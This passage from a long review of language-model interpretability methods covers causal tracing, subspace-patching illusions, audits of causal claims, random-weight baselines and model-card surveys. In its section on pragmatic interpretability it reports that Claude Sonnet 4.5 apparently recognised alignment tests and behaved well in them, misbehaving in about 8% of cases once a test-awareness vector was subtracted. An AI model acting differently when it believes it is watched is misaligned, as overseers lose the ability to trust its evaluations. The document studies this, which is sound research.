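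Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) found in *KnowledgeDebugger* that a trace can change with the wording of the prompt. In GPT-2 XL, traces for three prompts about the Eiffel Tower being in Paris pointed to layers 12, 16 and 20, and traces for two slightly different prompts about the Space Needle pointed to layers 18 and 14. These are also chosen examples, because the tool is meant for exploring single cases before a proper experiment, and the team say the variation needs deeper study. But readers can check whether a trace changes in any tracing notebook by rephrasing the prompt.

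To see what an edit does inside the model, the same team used ROME to change Elon Musk's birthplace to Germany and read off the most likely next words at each layer. The first sign of South Africa appeared at layer 39 in the original model, whereas "Germany" ranked first by layer 24 in the edited one. The edited model gave the intended answer but seems to have reached it differently, which counts against the idea that ROME simply rewrites the stored fact.

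A reader who tried only examples that work would also miss ROME's worst failure. When Benz and colleagues edited the model to place China in Antarctica, its perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text) rose fifty-fold. Earlier researchers had traced such collapses to subjects that are a single token at the start of the prompt, so "The Space Needle", which is several tokens long, would never trigger one. A corrected version of ROME avoids these collapses.

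Researchers still use tracing to choose layers. *Moir* (2026) uses it to justify its choice of layers in six models. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) also starts from a trace, which suggested layers 3 to 10 of Gemma 2 2B, but adds a comparison of eight ranges of layers on the same 1,000 facts. The comparison, rather than the trace, justifies the choice because it measures editing directly.

### What later notebooks passed on

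Others have turned causal tracing into tutorials. Late in 2023, months after Hase and colleagues' paper appeared, Arora (2023) published the notebook *Causal Tracing (ROME)*, which reproduces the first example from the original causal tracing paper and introduces the method as a way to find where language models store facts. The notebook helps people learn the software, but one example can't support that description of the method. The original paper averaged results over a thousand prompts, which are in another document.

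A tutorial for the software library mlxterp has a more basic problem. It ranks the "most important layers" using "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of" as the clean prompt and the same sentence about the Louvre as the corrupted one, but both buildings are in Paris. If the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.90 on the first prompt and 0.88 on the second, there is only a difference of 0.02 to restore. The code would still run and produce a plot, but the ranking would give almost no information about how the model recalls the city.

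Nobody seems to have tested experimentally whether readers of causal tracing notebooks notice such things. The closest evidence comes from *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), in which Kaur and colleagues studied two older tools for explaining a model's predictions, SHAP and the additive models in the InterpretML package. They interviewed six data scientists about common problems in their work, watched 11 others try to find such problems with the tools, and surveyed 197 more. According to Jude's (2020) summary, the participants tended to trust the tools too much.

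These were professionals using tools meant for them, so students who open a notebook in class are unlikely to be more sceptical. But the two tools show how a model's inputs relate to its predictions, and over-trust in them may not extend to heat maps of activations.

An author could make a tracing notebook harder to misread by adding a few code cells. The first could draw 20 facts at random and print every heat map, including those with no clear pattern. The next could edit each fact at the traced layer and at three others, then count how many edits still hold when the prompt is paraphrased. These 80 edits would show readers whether editing at the traced layer works any better. Under the heat maps, the author could add: "Bright squares mark activations that restore the answer, but they do not show which layer to edit."

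## Subspace patching: when a successful intervention misidentifies the cause

Running a patch on hundreds of prompts avoids the problem of hand-picked examples, but even a patch that works on all of them can mislead researchers about the cause. It may produce the expected answer by putting the model in a state that never occurs in normal use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes how this can happen when researchers patch one direction of an activation instead of the whole activation. The paper calls this an interpretability illusion, a term that some of the people who developed the method reject.

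### A patch that works for the wrong reason

Researchers patch a single direction when they think it represents one thing, such as whether a sentence's subject is plural. Let a be the activation they want to change, s the activation from the other run, and v the direction, scaled to a length of 1. The patched activation is

a' = a + (v·s − v·a)·v

It has the other run's score along v and keeps everything else from a.

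Makelov and colleagues illustrate the problem with a network of three hidden units, h1, h2 and h3. For an input x of −1 or +1, the units take the values (x, 0, x), and the output is 2·h2 + h3, which always equals x. The weights show that only h3 carries x to the output, because h1 does not affect the output and h2 is always 0.

Now suppose a researcher patches from x = +1 into x = −1 along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which is about (0.71, 0.71, 0). The two activations, (1, 0, 1) and (−1, 0, −1), score 0.71 and −0.71 along v. The difference is 1.41, and multiplying it by v gives (1, 1, 0). The patched activation is therefore

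(−1, 0, −1) + (1, 1, 0) = (0, 1, −1)

and the output is 2 × 1 − 1 = +1 instead of −1. The same patch works for any pair of inputs, so running more examples would never reveal the problem.

Normally h3 determines the output, but someone who saw only the outputs would conclude that h1 and h2 carry x to it. After the successful patch, h3 still holds −1. Patching h1 alone gives (1, 0, −1) and leaves the output at −1. Patching h2 alone changes nothing, because it is 0 in both runs. Patching the combined direction works because h1 differs between the runs and the formula adds half of that difference to h2, which affects the output. Makelov and colleagues call a direction like h1 causally disconnected and one like h2 dormant.

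### The same pattern in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for this in a real model, GPT-2 Small, using a well-studied task. The model is given a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John then gives something to someone, and it predicts "Mary" as the next word because that name has appeared only once. Earlier research had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal which of the two positions holds the repeated name, and that later heads use this signal to copy the other name. The layer 8 MLP sits between these two groups of heads but seemed to contribute little.

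Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS) to look for the signal. DAS trains a direction so that patching along it changes the model's output as intended. They trained one direction inside the layer 8 MLP and another in the residual stream just after that layer.

The MLP module has 3,072 hidden activations, which its output matrix maps to 768 dimensions. At least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions therefore have no effect on later computation. This let the team split the trained direction into a part that affects the matrix's output and a part that doesn't, and patch along each separately. In the residual stream, every direction can affect some later component, so as an approximation the team separated the part that affects three of the name-copying heads from the part that doesn't.

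The experiment measured how much of the model's preference for the right name each patch removed. At 100%, the two names tie on average, and above 100% the model prefers the wrong one.

| What the team patched | Preference removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| MLP module: trained direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP module: part that the matrix reads | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| MLP module: part that the matrix ignores | 0% | 0.0% |
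| MLP module: all hidden numbers | −8% | 0.0% |
| Residual stream: trained direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream: part that the three heads read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Residual stream: part that they ignore | 13.9% | 0.4% |
| Residual stream: whole activation | 123.6% | 54.8% |

Inside the MLP module, most of the effect depends on a part of the direction that cannot affect the output by itself. Patching the whole module even makes the model slightly more confident in the right name. In the residual stream, removing the corresponding part of the direction makes little difference, and the team counts that direction as a success for DAS.

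The team tested both directions on names, objects, places and a sentence template not used in training, so overfitting doesn't explain the MLP result. The use of a single direction doesn't explain it either. With 100 trained directions in the MLP module, the patch removed 62% of the preference, but only 17% once the team had separated the read and ignored parts.

In the most telling test, Makelov and colleagues trained a direction in an MLP module with random weights. They patched along that direction and added the resulting change in the random module's output to the real module's output. The effect was stronger than with the real weights. A random module has learned nothing about names, so a successful patch in the real module is poor evidence that the real module has learned anything about them.

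They expect such directions to be common. When two parts of a model communicate through the residual stream, any MLP module between them also receives the signal. The module's hidden activations will vary with the signal, partly in directions that its output matrix maps to zero. Other hidden directions can produce almost any change in the residual stream through that matrix. DAS only has to combine a direction that varies with the signal but has no effect on the output with one that produces the right change.

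The team found a similar pattern for facts in GPT-2 XL, where a trained direction could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They also showed that ROME edits in layers 20 to 35 closely resemble interventions on one direction. Removing the ignored part from these interventions eliminated almost all of their effect. This may explain why ROME can edit facts at layers that causal tracing doesn't identify.

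### The reply by Wu and colleagues

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, argue that these directions are not illusions. Inputs make activations vary in many directions, and there is no reason to expect later layers to use all of them. Even a direction that represents something faithfully will therefore usually have a component that doesn't affect later layers. Ordinary patching of whole activations copies such components too. On this view, Makelov and colleagues discovered a fact about how networks represent information, and a good method should be able to find it.

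The toy network has a second description that supports this view. Instead of treating h1 and h2 separately, a researcher can use the directions (1, 1, 0)/√2 and (1, −1, 0)/√2. The first contributes x to the output, the second contributes −x, and h3 contributes x, so the network computes

x − x + x

The patch replaces only the first x, which gives 1 − (−1) + (−1) = 1. Both descriptions predict the network's output for every input. If the second description is legitimate, the patch revealed a real route from x to the output that another route normally cancels.

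Wu and colleagues also doubt that the experiments found anything important in GPT-2. The MLP direction changed only 4.2% of answers on a task that the model gets right 91.6% of the time, compared with around 85% in one of their own studies. When they repeated the search with DAS, intervening on the residual stream after layer 8 changed about 70% of answers, while intervening on the MLP module changed 4%. A researcher who judged the DAS results by the share of answers changed would have chosen the right place without testing for illusions.

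They object to the other measure because it is a ratio. If the right name's probability fell from 0.505 to 0.5025, the patch would have removed about half of the preference without changing any answer. The warning is fair, but GPT-2's probabilities for the two names are rarely so close. On average it assigns the right name about 27 times the probability of the wrong one, and removing 46.7% of that preference would leave a ratio of about 6. Makelov and colleagues add that several heads carry the signal together, so a patch in one place could matter without changing the answer by itself.

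The criticism of the experiment on facts is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction may only produce one particular answer, and would not expect it to work for other facts. The experiment shows that DAS can force an answer, but provides little evidence about how often a properly trained direction misleads.

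### A flaw in both sides' use of the toy network

Wu and colleagues also applied the test for illusions to h3, which both sides agree carries x. They split its direction, (0, 0, 1), into an ignored part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a read part, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with the read part kept only 20% of the effect, so the test seems to wrongly flag h3's direction as an illusion.

The patching formula needs a direction of length 1, but (0, 0.4, 0.2) has a length of 0.45. Wu and colleagues write that rescaling would make the apparent illusion worse, but it would do the opposite, because the rescaled part keeps 100% of the effect.

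This doesn't fix the test, because the read part of the misleading direction, (1, 1, 0)/√2, points the same way and also keeps 100%. The toy network has a single output, which reads only one direction, so every split gives the same read part. Patching h1 and h2 separately does expose the problem. In GPT-2, the matrix reads 768 dimensions, and the test distinguished the MLP direction from the residual stream direction.

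### What remains in dispute

The two sides agree that patching along the MLP direction shifts GPT-2's preference, that the MLP module contributes little to the task without intervention, and that DAS can find a good direction in the residual stream. They disagree about whether a shift that changes so few answers matters, and about how to interpret such an effect where it is real. Makelov and colleagues see an illusion, whereas Wu and colleagues would see evidence of hidden causal structure.

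Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the module might contain two signals that cancel, as in x − x + x. They consider this unlikely because strong signals should rarely cancel almost exactly, and because the same argument would imply that nearly every MLP module between two communicating parts takes part in the task. They also admit that they treat attention heads and MLP modules as natural units. A researcher who freely mixed the two could redescribe the model so that the "illusory" direction looked meaningful.

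Choosing between these descriptions may be partly a matter of taste, but the random-weights result should count against any claim about what the MLP module learned. The choice hardly matters to someone who only wants to control the output.

### Later evidence

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) offers a more neutral term, "hidden pathway", for any unit, direction or circuit that is inactive on natural inputs but becomes active and affects behaviour during an intervention. The definition includes harmless cases, so finding a hidden pathway doesn't by itself refute a causal claim.

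Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were silent on every test prompt, and the researchers could switch them off to see which patches depended on them. In one task, the models had to choose "he" or "she" after prompts such as "The king from Paris said that". When DAS was trained on models with the more easily detected kinds of pathway, 81% to 100% of its successes relied mainly on those pathways. On subject–verb agreement, the share was at most 7% in GPT-2 but 47% to 76% in Qwen2.5-7B.

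Checking whether the patched activation looks normal failed as a safeguard. On the pronoun task, successes that depended on a planted pathway were typically closer to normal activations than genuine successes were. Liu and Chen got better results by testing later units. They forced these units back into the range they have in ordinary runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the model's preference disappeared. This identified most of the planted pathways that pushed single units out of range, but it was unreliable when every unit stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual.

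In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard patches failed this test. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B when Liu and Chen barred DAS from the most obvious directions. In that case, 49 of the 154 successful patches on subject–verb agreement depended on out-of-range activity. The low rate elsewhere partly supports Wu and colleagues' doubts about how common the problem is. But Liu and Chen patched only the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues expected fewer illusions, and their test detected at most 2.6% of the planted pathways that kept each unit in range.

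Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, compared distributed alignment search (DAS) with patching the whole activation at the same place. DAS had a significantly larger effect at 16,489 of 18,221 combinations of layer and sentence position across six small models. In one film review, for example, patching the whole activation at the word "cherished" in layer 10 produced 9% of the effect of swapping the entire input, while patching only the DAS direction within that activation produced 86%.

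Patching part of an activation can change the output more than patching all of it when the rest has the opposite effect. In the toy network, patching the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 changes the output by +2, patching (1, −1, 0)/√2 changes it by −2 and patching h3 changes it by +2, for a total of +2. The usual DAS training objective keeps rewarding larger effects, so DAS tends to select parts whose effects the rest of the activation would counteract. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained it to match the effect of patching the whole activation instead, most of the excess effect disappeared.

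At 4,300 of the places, DAS changed the output although patching the whole activation had no significant positive effect, even when combined with patching one other part of the sentence. Most of these effects were small, and the median was 4% of the effect of swapping the input. Tanyel and Ayvaz leave open whether to call them illusions or hidden structure. A larger effect from patching a subspace than from patching the whole activation doesn't prove an illusion either. Patching the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues endorse removed 140.7% of the preference, while patching the whole activation removed 123.6%.

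### What to print beside a successful patch

A notebook needs three checks beside a successful patch, because each can miss a problem that another catches. In the toy network, patching from +1 into −1 would give these results:

| Check | Result | Warning? |
|---|---|---|
| Patch each component of the direction alone | Output stays at −1 for both h1 and h2 | Yes |
| Compare patched values with normal ones | h2 is 1, but is always 0 in normal use | Yes |
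| Patch the whole layer | Output becomes +1, as with the direction | No |

In GPT-2's MLP module, by contrast, patching the whole layer gives the clearest warning, with −8% against 46.7% for the direction.

To test a direction's components in an MLP module, the author can split the direction into a part that affects the module's output and a part that the output matrix maps to zero, then rescale each to length 1 before patching. For a direction in the residual stream, the notebook should name the later heads that the author used to make the split, because choosing different heads could change the result.

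To compare the patched values with normal use, the author could run a few hundred unpatched prompts and print the range of each value beside its patched value. Given Liu and Chen's results, the comparison should include later layers as well as the patched one. The ranges should come from prompts that normally produce the same answer as the patched run.

The whole-layer patch should use the same prompts and place as the direction patch. Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting the ratio between the two effects with its margin of error. If patching the whole layer has no clear effect, they advise against treating the success of the direction patch as evidence that the model uses that place.

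For the MLP direction in GPT-2, a notebook could then print "Direction 46.7%, read part 13.5%, ignored part 0%, whole module −8%." These figures would support the claim that patching along this direction shifts the model towards the other name, but not that the module normally carries the signal. The residual-stream direction supports a stronger claim, partly because Makelov and colleagues also checked which earlier parts of the model write to it on unpatched prompts. Only the heads already known to send the signal wrote different values for the two name orders.

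## Two audits of causal language in interpretability papers

In the dispute over subspace patching, both sides largely accepted the measurements but disagreed about how to describe them. Two 2026 papers examined such descriptions across many studies. In February, Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of claims with the evidence behind them. In May, Lin and Liu, in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, checked whether papers state the conditions their causal claims depend on. Both audits found a real problem, though neither measured its size well, and both papers include a checklist that notebook authors could use.

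### Wording scored against evidence

Joshi and colleagues took 186 claims from 50 papers published between 2021 and 2026. They scored each claim twice on the ladder of association, intervention and counterfactual, once for the method and once for the wording:

| Level | Typical methods | Typical wording |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Association | Training a classifier on activations, recording when a feature is active | "correlates with", "predicts" |
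| 2. Intervention | Patching, steering, removing a component | "causally affects", "mediates" |
| 3. Counterfactual | Testing whether a component is necessary or unique | "encodes", "computes", "the circuit" |

The gap is the wording's level minus the method's level, or zero if the wording is weaker. For example, the gap is 1 when researchers patch some attention heads and call them "the circuit" for a task, because "the" can suggest that no other set of heads could perform the task.

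Of the 185 claims the team could score, 99 (53.5%) had a gap, which was one level for 76 claims and two levels for 23. Strong wording was about as common in the rest of a paper as in its abstract (52.9% against 53.3%), so lack of space in abstracts doesn't explain it. Papers that search for circuits had the highest average rate, at 64%, and applied papers had the lowest, at 35%.

Joshi and colleagues warn against citing these figures as evidence that the findings themselves are unreliable. One paper in the sample described an algorithm as fully reverse-engineered, a stronger claim than its methods support, yet several groups have since replicated its results. Many researchers also write "encodes" when they mean only that a classifier can predict something from the activations. Other researchers will understand this, but a policy-maker who reads only the abstract may not.

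### How firm the 53.5% is

Claude Opus 4.5 did the original scoring, with some human oversight. The team checked 43 of the claims against the papers and found that 84% needed no correction. Seven language models then scored all 186 claims again from the same written instructions, and their gap rates ranged from 34.4% (DeepSeek V3) to 65.6% (Mistral Large). Claude Opus 4.5, one of the seven, had a rate of 41.9% this time.

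The published confidence interval of 44% to 63% covers only variation between papers, so it is too narrow. The team set a target in advance for agreement between the models: a Krippendorff's alpha above 0.6, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance. Alpha was 0.66 for methods but only 0.56 for wording, which is harder to judge.

The result also depends on how one reads conventional phrases such as "the circuit". In 12 of the 99 cases, the gap came only from such a phrase, and not counting these as gaps lowers the rate to 47.0%.

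"Encodes" is a bigger problem, because Joshi and colleagues classify it inconsistently. Their scoring instructions put it at level 3, but their checklist for authors gives "X encodes Y" as an example of an association. An author could therefore train a classifier, write "encodes" and pass the checklist, but the audit would still count the claim as a two-level gap. If all 23 two-level gaps came from this word, scoring it as the checklist does would reduce the overall rate to 41%. Rescoring any one-level gaps that depend on it would reduce the rate further. The paper is also inconsistent about swapping part of an activation between two inputs, which is level 2 in the instructions and level 3 in the checklist.

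The audit is good evidence that strong wording is common, but it doesn't support a figure more precise than "about half." Outsiders can't easily recheck the scores because the team has not published the list of papers.

### Unstated assumptions

A claim can be on the same rung of the ladder as its evidence and still name the wrong cause. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a small example. A network copies its input, 0 or 1, to two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. One researcher switches off B, sees no change in the output and concludes that A produces it. Another switches off A, also sees no change and concludes that B produces it. Both ran a proper intervention, but neither experiment distinguishes between the two explanations.

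A further experiment can settle whether the explanation needs both units. If a researcher sets A to 1 while the input is 0, the output becomes 1, which nobody could predict from an explanation that leaves out A. The same test on B rules out explanations that leave out B, so the explanation must include both.

The first researcher had assumed that no other unit could do A's job. This is an identification assumption, a condition that must hold for an experiment's result to single out the claimed cause. Lin and Liu want interpretability researchers to state such assumptions, as economists do when they claim that a policy caused an outcome. They distinguish identification from validation. The size of a patch's effect validates the patch only by showing that something changed. Identification requires a reason to attribute that change to one mechanism and no other.

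Lin and Liu first audited ten papers, and one person did all the coding. None of the papers had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed some in passing. The other four stated none. No paper directly tested whether its assumptions might be false, although three included a partial analysis. Eight at least partly treated a measure of success as if it established the cause. The other two were about how such measures fail, and one of these was Makelov and colleagues' study of subspace patching.

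Lin and Liu then had two people code 30 papers. Again, no paper had a dedicated section. Between 19 and 26 papers treated a measure of success as causal support, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the coders' disagreements.

### Problems with the second audit

The zero out of 30 adds almost nothing to the zero out of ten, because the coders of the larger sample saw only each paper's title, abstract, venue, year and type of method. A section on assumptions would be in the body of the paper. The finding therefore rests on ten papers that Lin and Liu picked by hand. Even if they had picked at random, zero out of ten would be compatible with a true share of up to about 31%.

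The coders also often disagreed about whether a paper disclosed assumptions. They gave the same answer for 57% of the papers, and their Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 1 when coders always agree, was 0.26. Lin and Liu argue that this strengthens their case, since clearly stated assumptions would have been easy to code. That may partly explain the disagreement, but vague coding rules or uninformative abstracts would have produced it too.

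Lin and Liu also misdescribe some of the papers they audited. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) extracted features from a one-layer transformer, but Lin and Liu write that they attributed behaviour to features in GPT-2, a far larger model. Makelov and colleagues, whose paper Lin and Liu call their anchor case, split one direction into two parts and found that neither had much effect alone. Lin and Liu instead report that a second direction, at right angles to the first, produced the same change in behaviour.

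The coding of *Scaling Monosemanticity* also looks harsh. Lin and Liu recorded it as having no explicit statement of assumptions, but Templeton and colleagues warned that their dictionary was incomplete and that a feature's effects might differ from what its activations suggest. "Partial discussion" would have been fairer. These errors don't change the finding that no paper had a dedicated section, but they make the finer counts less reliable than that finding.

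### Two checklists for one sentence

Suppose a notebook adds a coffee feature to a chat model's activations while the model answers 200 everyday questions. The share of answers that mention coffee rises from 1% to 60%, and 20 random vectors of the same length leave it at 1%. Under the chart, the author writes, "This feature makes the model talk about coffee."

Joshi and colleagues' checklist has seven items, which the author could fill in like this:

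| Item | Entry for the coffee notebook |
|---|---|
| Quantity measured | Change in the share of answers that mention coffee |
| Level of the method | Intervention |
| Level of the claim | Intervention if "makes" means "can make"; counterfactual if it means the model needs this feature to talk about coffee |
| Is the method's level high enough? | Yes on the first reading, no on the second |
| Alternatives not ruled out | Other features may have the same effect; this one may respond to the letters "coff" |
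| What the author varied | Questions and random vectors, but not the strength or the random seed |
| Where the claim applies | This model and layer, everyday questions in English |

The author probably meant "can make", so the sentence passes the level check. It still needs rewriting because a reader could easily take it the other way, as the third row shows.

Lin and Liu's rule has five parts:

1. State in the abstract whether the claim is about causes or only about an association.
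2. If it is about causes, name the strategy that identifies the cause.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons and evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, provide a test, an analysis of what happens if it is false, or a description of a result that would count against it.
5. Discuss how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed.

A notebook has no abstract, so the first two parts would go in the opening text: "We claim that adding this feature causes more mentions of coffee. We compare steered answers with unsteered ones and with answers steered by random vectors." The other three parts fit in a table:

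| Assumption | Test | Conclusion if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The effect depends on the vector's direction | Random vectors of equal length | Any push of this size brings up coffee |
| The direction represents coffee, not a spelling | Count "espresso" and "coffin" in the answers | The feature promotes words that begin with "coff" |
| An answer that contains the word is about coffee | Read 50 of the answers | The feature inserts the word into answers about other things |

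The last column is Lin and Liu's most useful addition. Joshi and colleagues ask authors to list the remaining alternatives, but an author can do that without considering how each would affect the conclusion. However, their checklist takes only a few minutes and also works for claims that aren't causal.

Authors don't need to defend assumptions that their claim doesn't use. Lin and Liu name two assumptions behind SAE steering, that the dictionary matches the model's own units and that its features can't be split into simpler ones. Both are doubtful. Lin and Liu cite Leask and colleagues, who found that about a third of the features in a larger SAE were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data. But the coffee author needs these assumptions only to claim that the feature is the model's own concept of coffee. Steering can work even if it isn't.

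### The sentence rewritten

The right wording depends on what the notebook did. These versions use invented figures:

| Evidence | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Activations recorded on a set of texts | "This feature is active on 92% of our texts that mention coffee and 3% of those that don't." |
| Steering | "Adding this feature at twice its highest recorded activation raised mentions of coffee from 1% to 60% of answers to 200 everyday questions. Random vectors of equal length did not." |
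| Removing the feature from ordinary runs | "Without this feature, the model mentioned coffee in 70% of its answers about breakfast drinks instead of 80%." |
| One answer generated again with the same random numbers and without the feature | "Under the Gumbel account of sampling, this answer would have recommended tea if we had removed the feature." |

The steering sentence is closest to the original. The sentence about removal shows that the unsteered model relies only slightly on the feature, which a reader would not infer from the original.

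Authors could get a second opinion on their wording cheaply. Joshi and colleagues estimate that their 1,468 automated scores cost about $139, or roughly 10 cents each. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) describes a similar tool, which prompts a language model to check whether a written explanation of a circuit includes the evidence on a checklist. Since the models in Joshi and colleagues' audit disagreed so often, authors should use such scores to find sentences to recheck, not to certify their wording. Checking only the text also can't establish whether the author ran the controls.

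### Comparing with an untrained network

Even the first and most modest sentence in the table may show nothing about what the model learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of the brain that seemed to respond. The researchers had run many comparisons without correcting for their number, so some came out positive by chance.

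A network with random weights, which has learned nothing, is the equivalent of the salmon in interpretability. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia, a family of open language models, and on copies with randomised weights. They had another language model label 100 features from each SAE, then tested how well the labels predicted where the features were active. In the larger models, the scores for trained and random networks were similar.

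This is possible because a random network's activations still carry some information about the input word, so a feature can respond to the single word "coffee" and be labelled accurately. Heap and colleagues found that features from random networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens, while those from trained networks responded to a wider range in later layers. The author who reported the coffee feature could therefore also report how many different words activate it. A feature that also responds to "barista" and "espresso" is better evidence of learning than one that responds only to "coffee".

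The problem may not affect every model. Heap and colleagues note that Bricken and colleagues could tell trained from random one-layer models by their label scores. Heap and colleagues also found a clearer difference in the smallest models they tested.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a trained language model and randomised part of the SAE instead. Their baselines scored 0.87 for labels, against 0.90 for ordinary SAEs, and 0.73 against 0.72 for making targeted changes to the model's answers. These results are slightly weaker evidence against SAEs than they appear, because training still adjusted the rest of each SAE. In one baseline, training could also move the directions, as long as each kept a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point, so training could determine up to 36% of a direction's squared length.

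Their other experiment avoids this difficulty. They built artificial activations from 3,200 known features and checked how many the SAEs found. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, three of the four SAE designs found only 7% to 9% of the features, although they explained about 71% of the variance. The fourth found 43%.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a simple test. Researchers apply the same method to many randomised copies of the network and calculate

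p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well) / (1 + number of copies)

If 3 of 100 random copies match the trained network, p is 4/101, or about 4%. With 20 copies, the lowest possible p is 1/21, just under the usual 5% threshold.

The paper reports three trials with 100 random copies each. In the first, classifiers read the sentiment of film reviews from the activations of BERT, an older Google language model. They beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer, but never did significantly better than classifiers trained on the random copies. Presumably words such as "awful" are enough on their own to reveal the sentiment. In the second trial, on parts of speech, the classifiers did significantly better than those trained on the random copies only at the middle layers.

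The third trial shows that a finding can pass the test. Classifiers predicted the location of places from their names in a small Pythia model. Much of this information was already in the word embeddings, which explained about 45% of the variation in location. Passing the embeddings through random layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained model's last layers did clearly better than the random ones, so training had added information about location.

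A notebook that tests every layer needs more random copies. BERT's standard version has 12 layers, and the simplest correction for 12 tests lowers the threshold from 5% to about 0.4%. With 100 copies, p can't go below about 1%, so no layer could pass. The author would need at least 239 copies.

A network with random weights is a suitable baseline for the sentence about when the feature is active, but not for the one about steering. Such a network writes nonsense with or without steering, so a better control is to steer the trained model with random vectors.

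### The pragmatic objection

Many developers don't care whether a feature is the true cause of anything, as long as the method works. Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved towards this view in December 2025 with *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which recommends judging research by results on a "proxy task", a measurable task that stands in for a larger goal. The team had spent much of 2024 improving how well SAEs reconstruct activations, and in hindsight felt it had learned little from the reconstruction scores. It learned more by trying SAEs on practical tasks, where they were often disappointing.

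The team's main example is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model misbehaved in 0% of Anthropic's alignment tests, apparently because it recognised them as tests. When Anthropic researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. They only partly understood what was happening in the model, and the vector came from a single pair of prompts.

Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy task is informative about the larger goal only if it rules out other explanations that would succeed on the proxy but fail elsewhere. They cite classifiers built on SAE features, which failed on data unlike their training data. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shares the pragmatic outlook but adds that a practical benchmark without a baseline or a margin of error can also produce spurious findings. Lin and Liu concede that their rule applies only to papers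 that use causal language, so engineers can avoid it by describing what they did and what happened.

The Sonnet audit partly supports the critics. The 8% figure is useful evidence about the model's alignment only if steering revealed behaviour that the model would show outside tests, rather than disrupting the model and causing it to misbehave. Google DeepMind calls ruling out such side effects a core difficulty. Whether they occurred is a causal question, and controls such as random vectors would help to answer it.

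The pragmatists have the stronger argument about the SAE classifiers. Google DeepMind expected these classifiers to work well on unfamiliar data and learned by testing them that they didn't. Joshi and colleagues argue that causal theory makes this failure predictable, but they offer that explanation after the fact and acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether their framework predicts failures in advance. The Google DeepMind team also advises researchers to test on different data and look for ways the proxy could diverge from the real goal, which would catch many of the same problems.

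The evidence the coffee author must provide therefore depends on how the result will be used. A café that wants its chatbot to mention coffee needs to know how often steering works on new questions and whether it has side effects. To explain why an unsteered model keeps recommending coffee, an auditor instead needs evidence from normal runs.

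## Model cards on Hugging Face and the legal duties behind them

Many people who download an artefact will read only its model card, however careful the author's evidence is. Surveys of cards on Hugging Face suggest that developers often leave out the limits and unsuitable uses that matter most for a steered model, though estimates of how often vary greatly. The law does little to correct these omissions, because the EU's documentation duties almost never apply to someone who only adds a steering vector, but the base model's licence may require more documentation.

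### How many models have a card

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg collected data on 1.86 million Hugging Face models for *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025). About 67% had a card, and the median card had 238 words. A card of that length would average about 26 words for each of the nine fields that Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2018.

They also traced which models developers had adapted from which others. Cards tended to get shorter with successive adaptations and to rely more on templates and automatically generated text. This is a bad sign for steered models, which are always adapted from other models.

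Popular models are better documented. Chae, Kim and colleagues found cards for 498 of the 500 most-downloaded models in January 2026 (*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, 2026). A month later, Wu, Yang and colleagues compared the top tenth of 66,909 models by downloads with the bottom 80% (*Learning From the Best*, 2026). The median card had 451 words in the top group and 234 in the bottom group.

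Within the top 500, download numbers no longer predicted how much a card covered. The developer mattered more, with cards from Meta and Google containing more safety-related keywords than Qwen's. Keyword counts tend to overstate how much safety testing was done, though. Chae and colleagues found at least one keyword related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks in 256 of the 500 cards, but it is unlikely that half of these models had been tested for such risks.

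### Out-of-scope uses: missing from 99% of cards, or present in 60%

The surveys' results differ most on the field where a developer says what a model should not be used for. Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues (2025), in *Model Hubs and Beyond*, found it missing from 99% of cards, while Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, found it present in roughly 60%.

Much of the difference probably comes from the samples. Kadasi and colleagues examined only models that classify text as positive, negative or neutral. They took the 500 most-downloaded of 1,207 such models, but the first 100 accounted for more than 99.99% of downloads, so the other 400 were rarely downloaded. Mamirov and colleagues chose 100 cards from models of many types and sizes. They describe the selection only briefly, so it may well have favoured prominent models with better cards.

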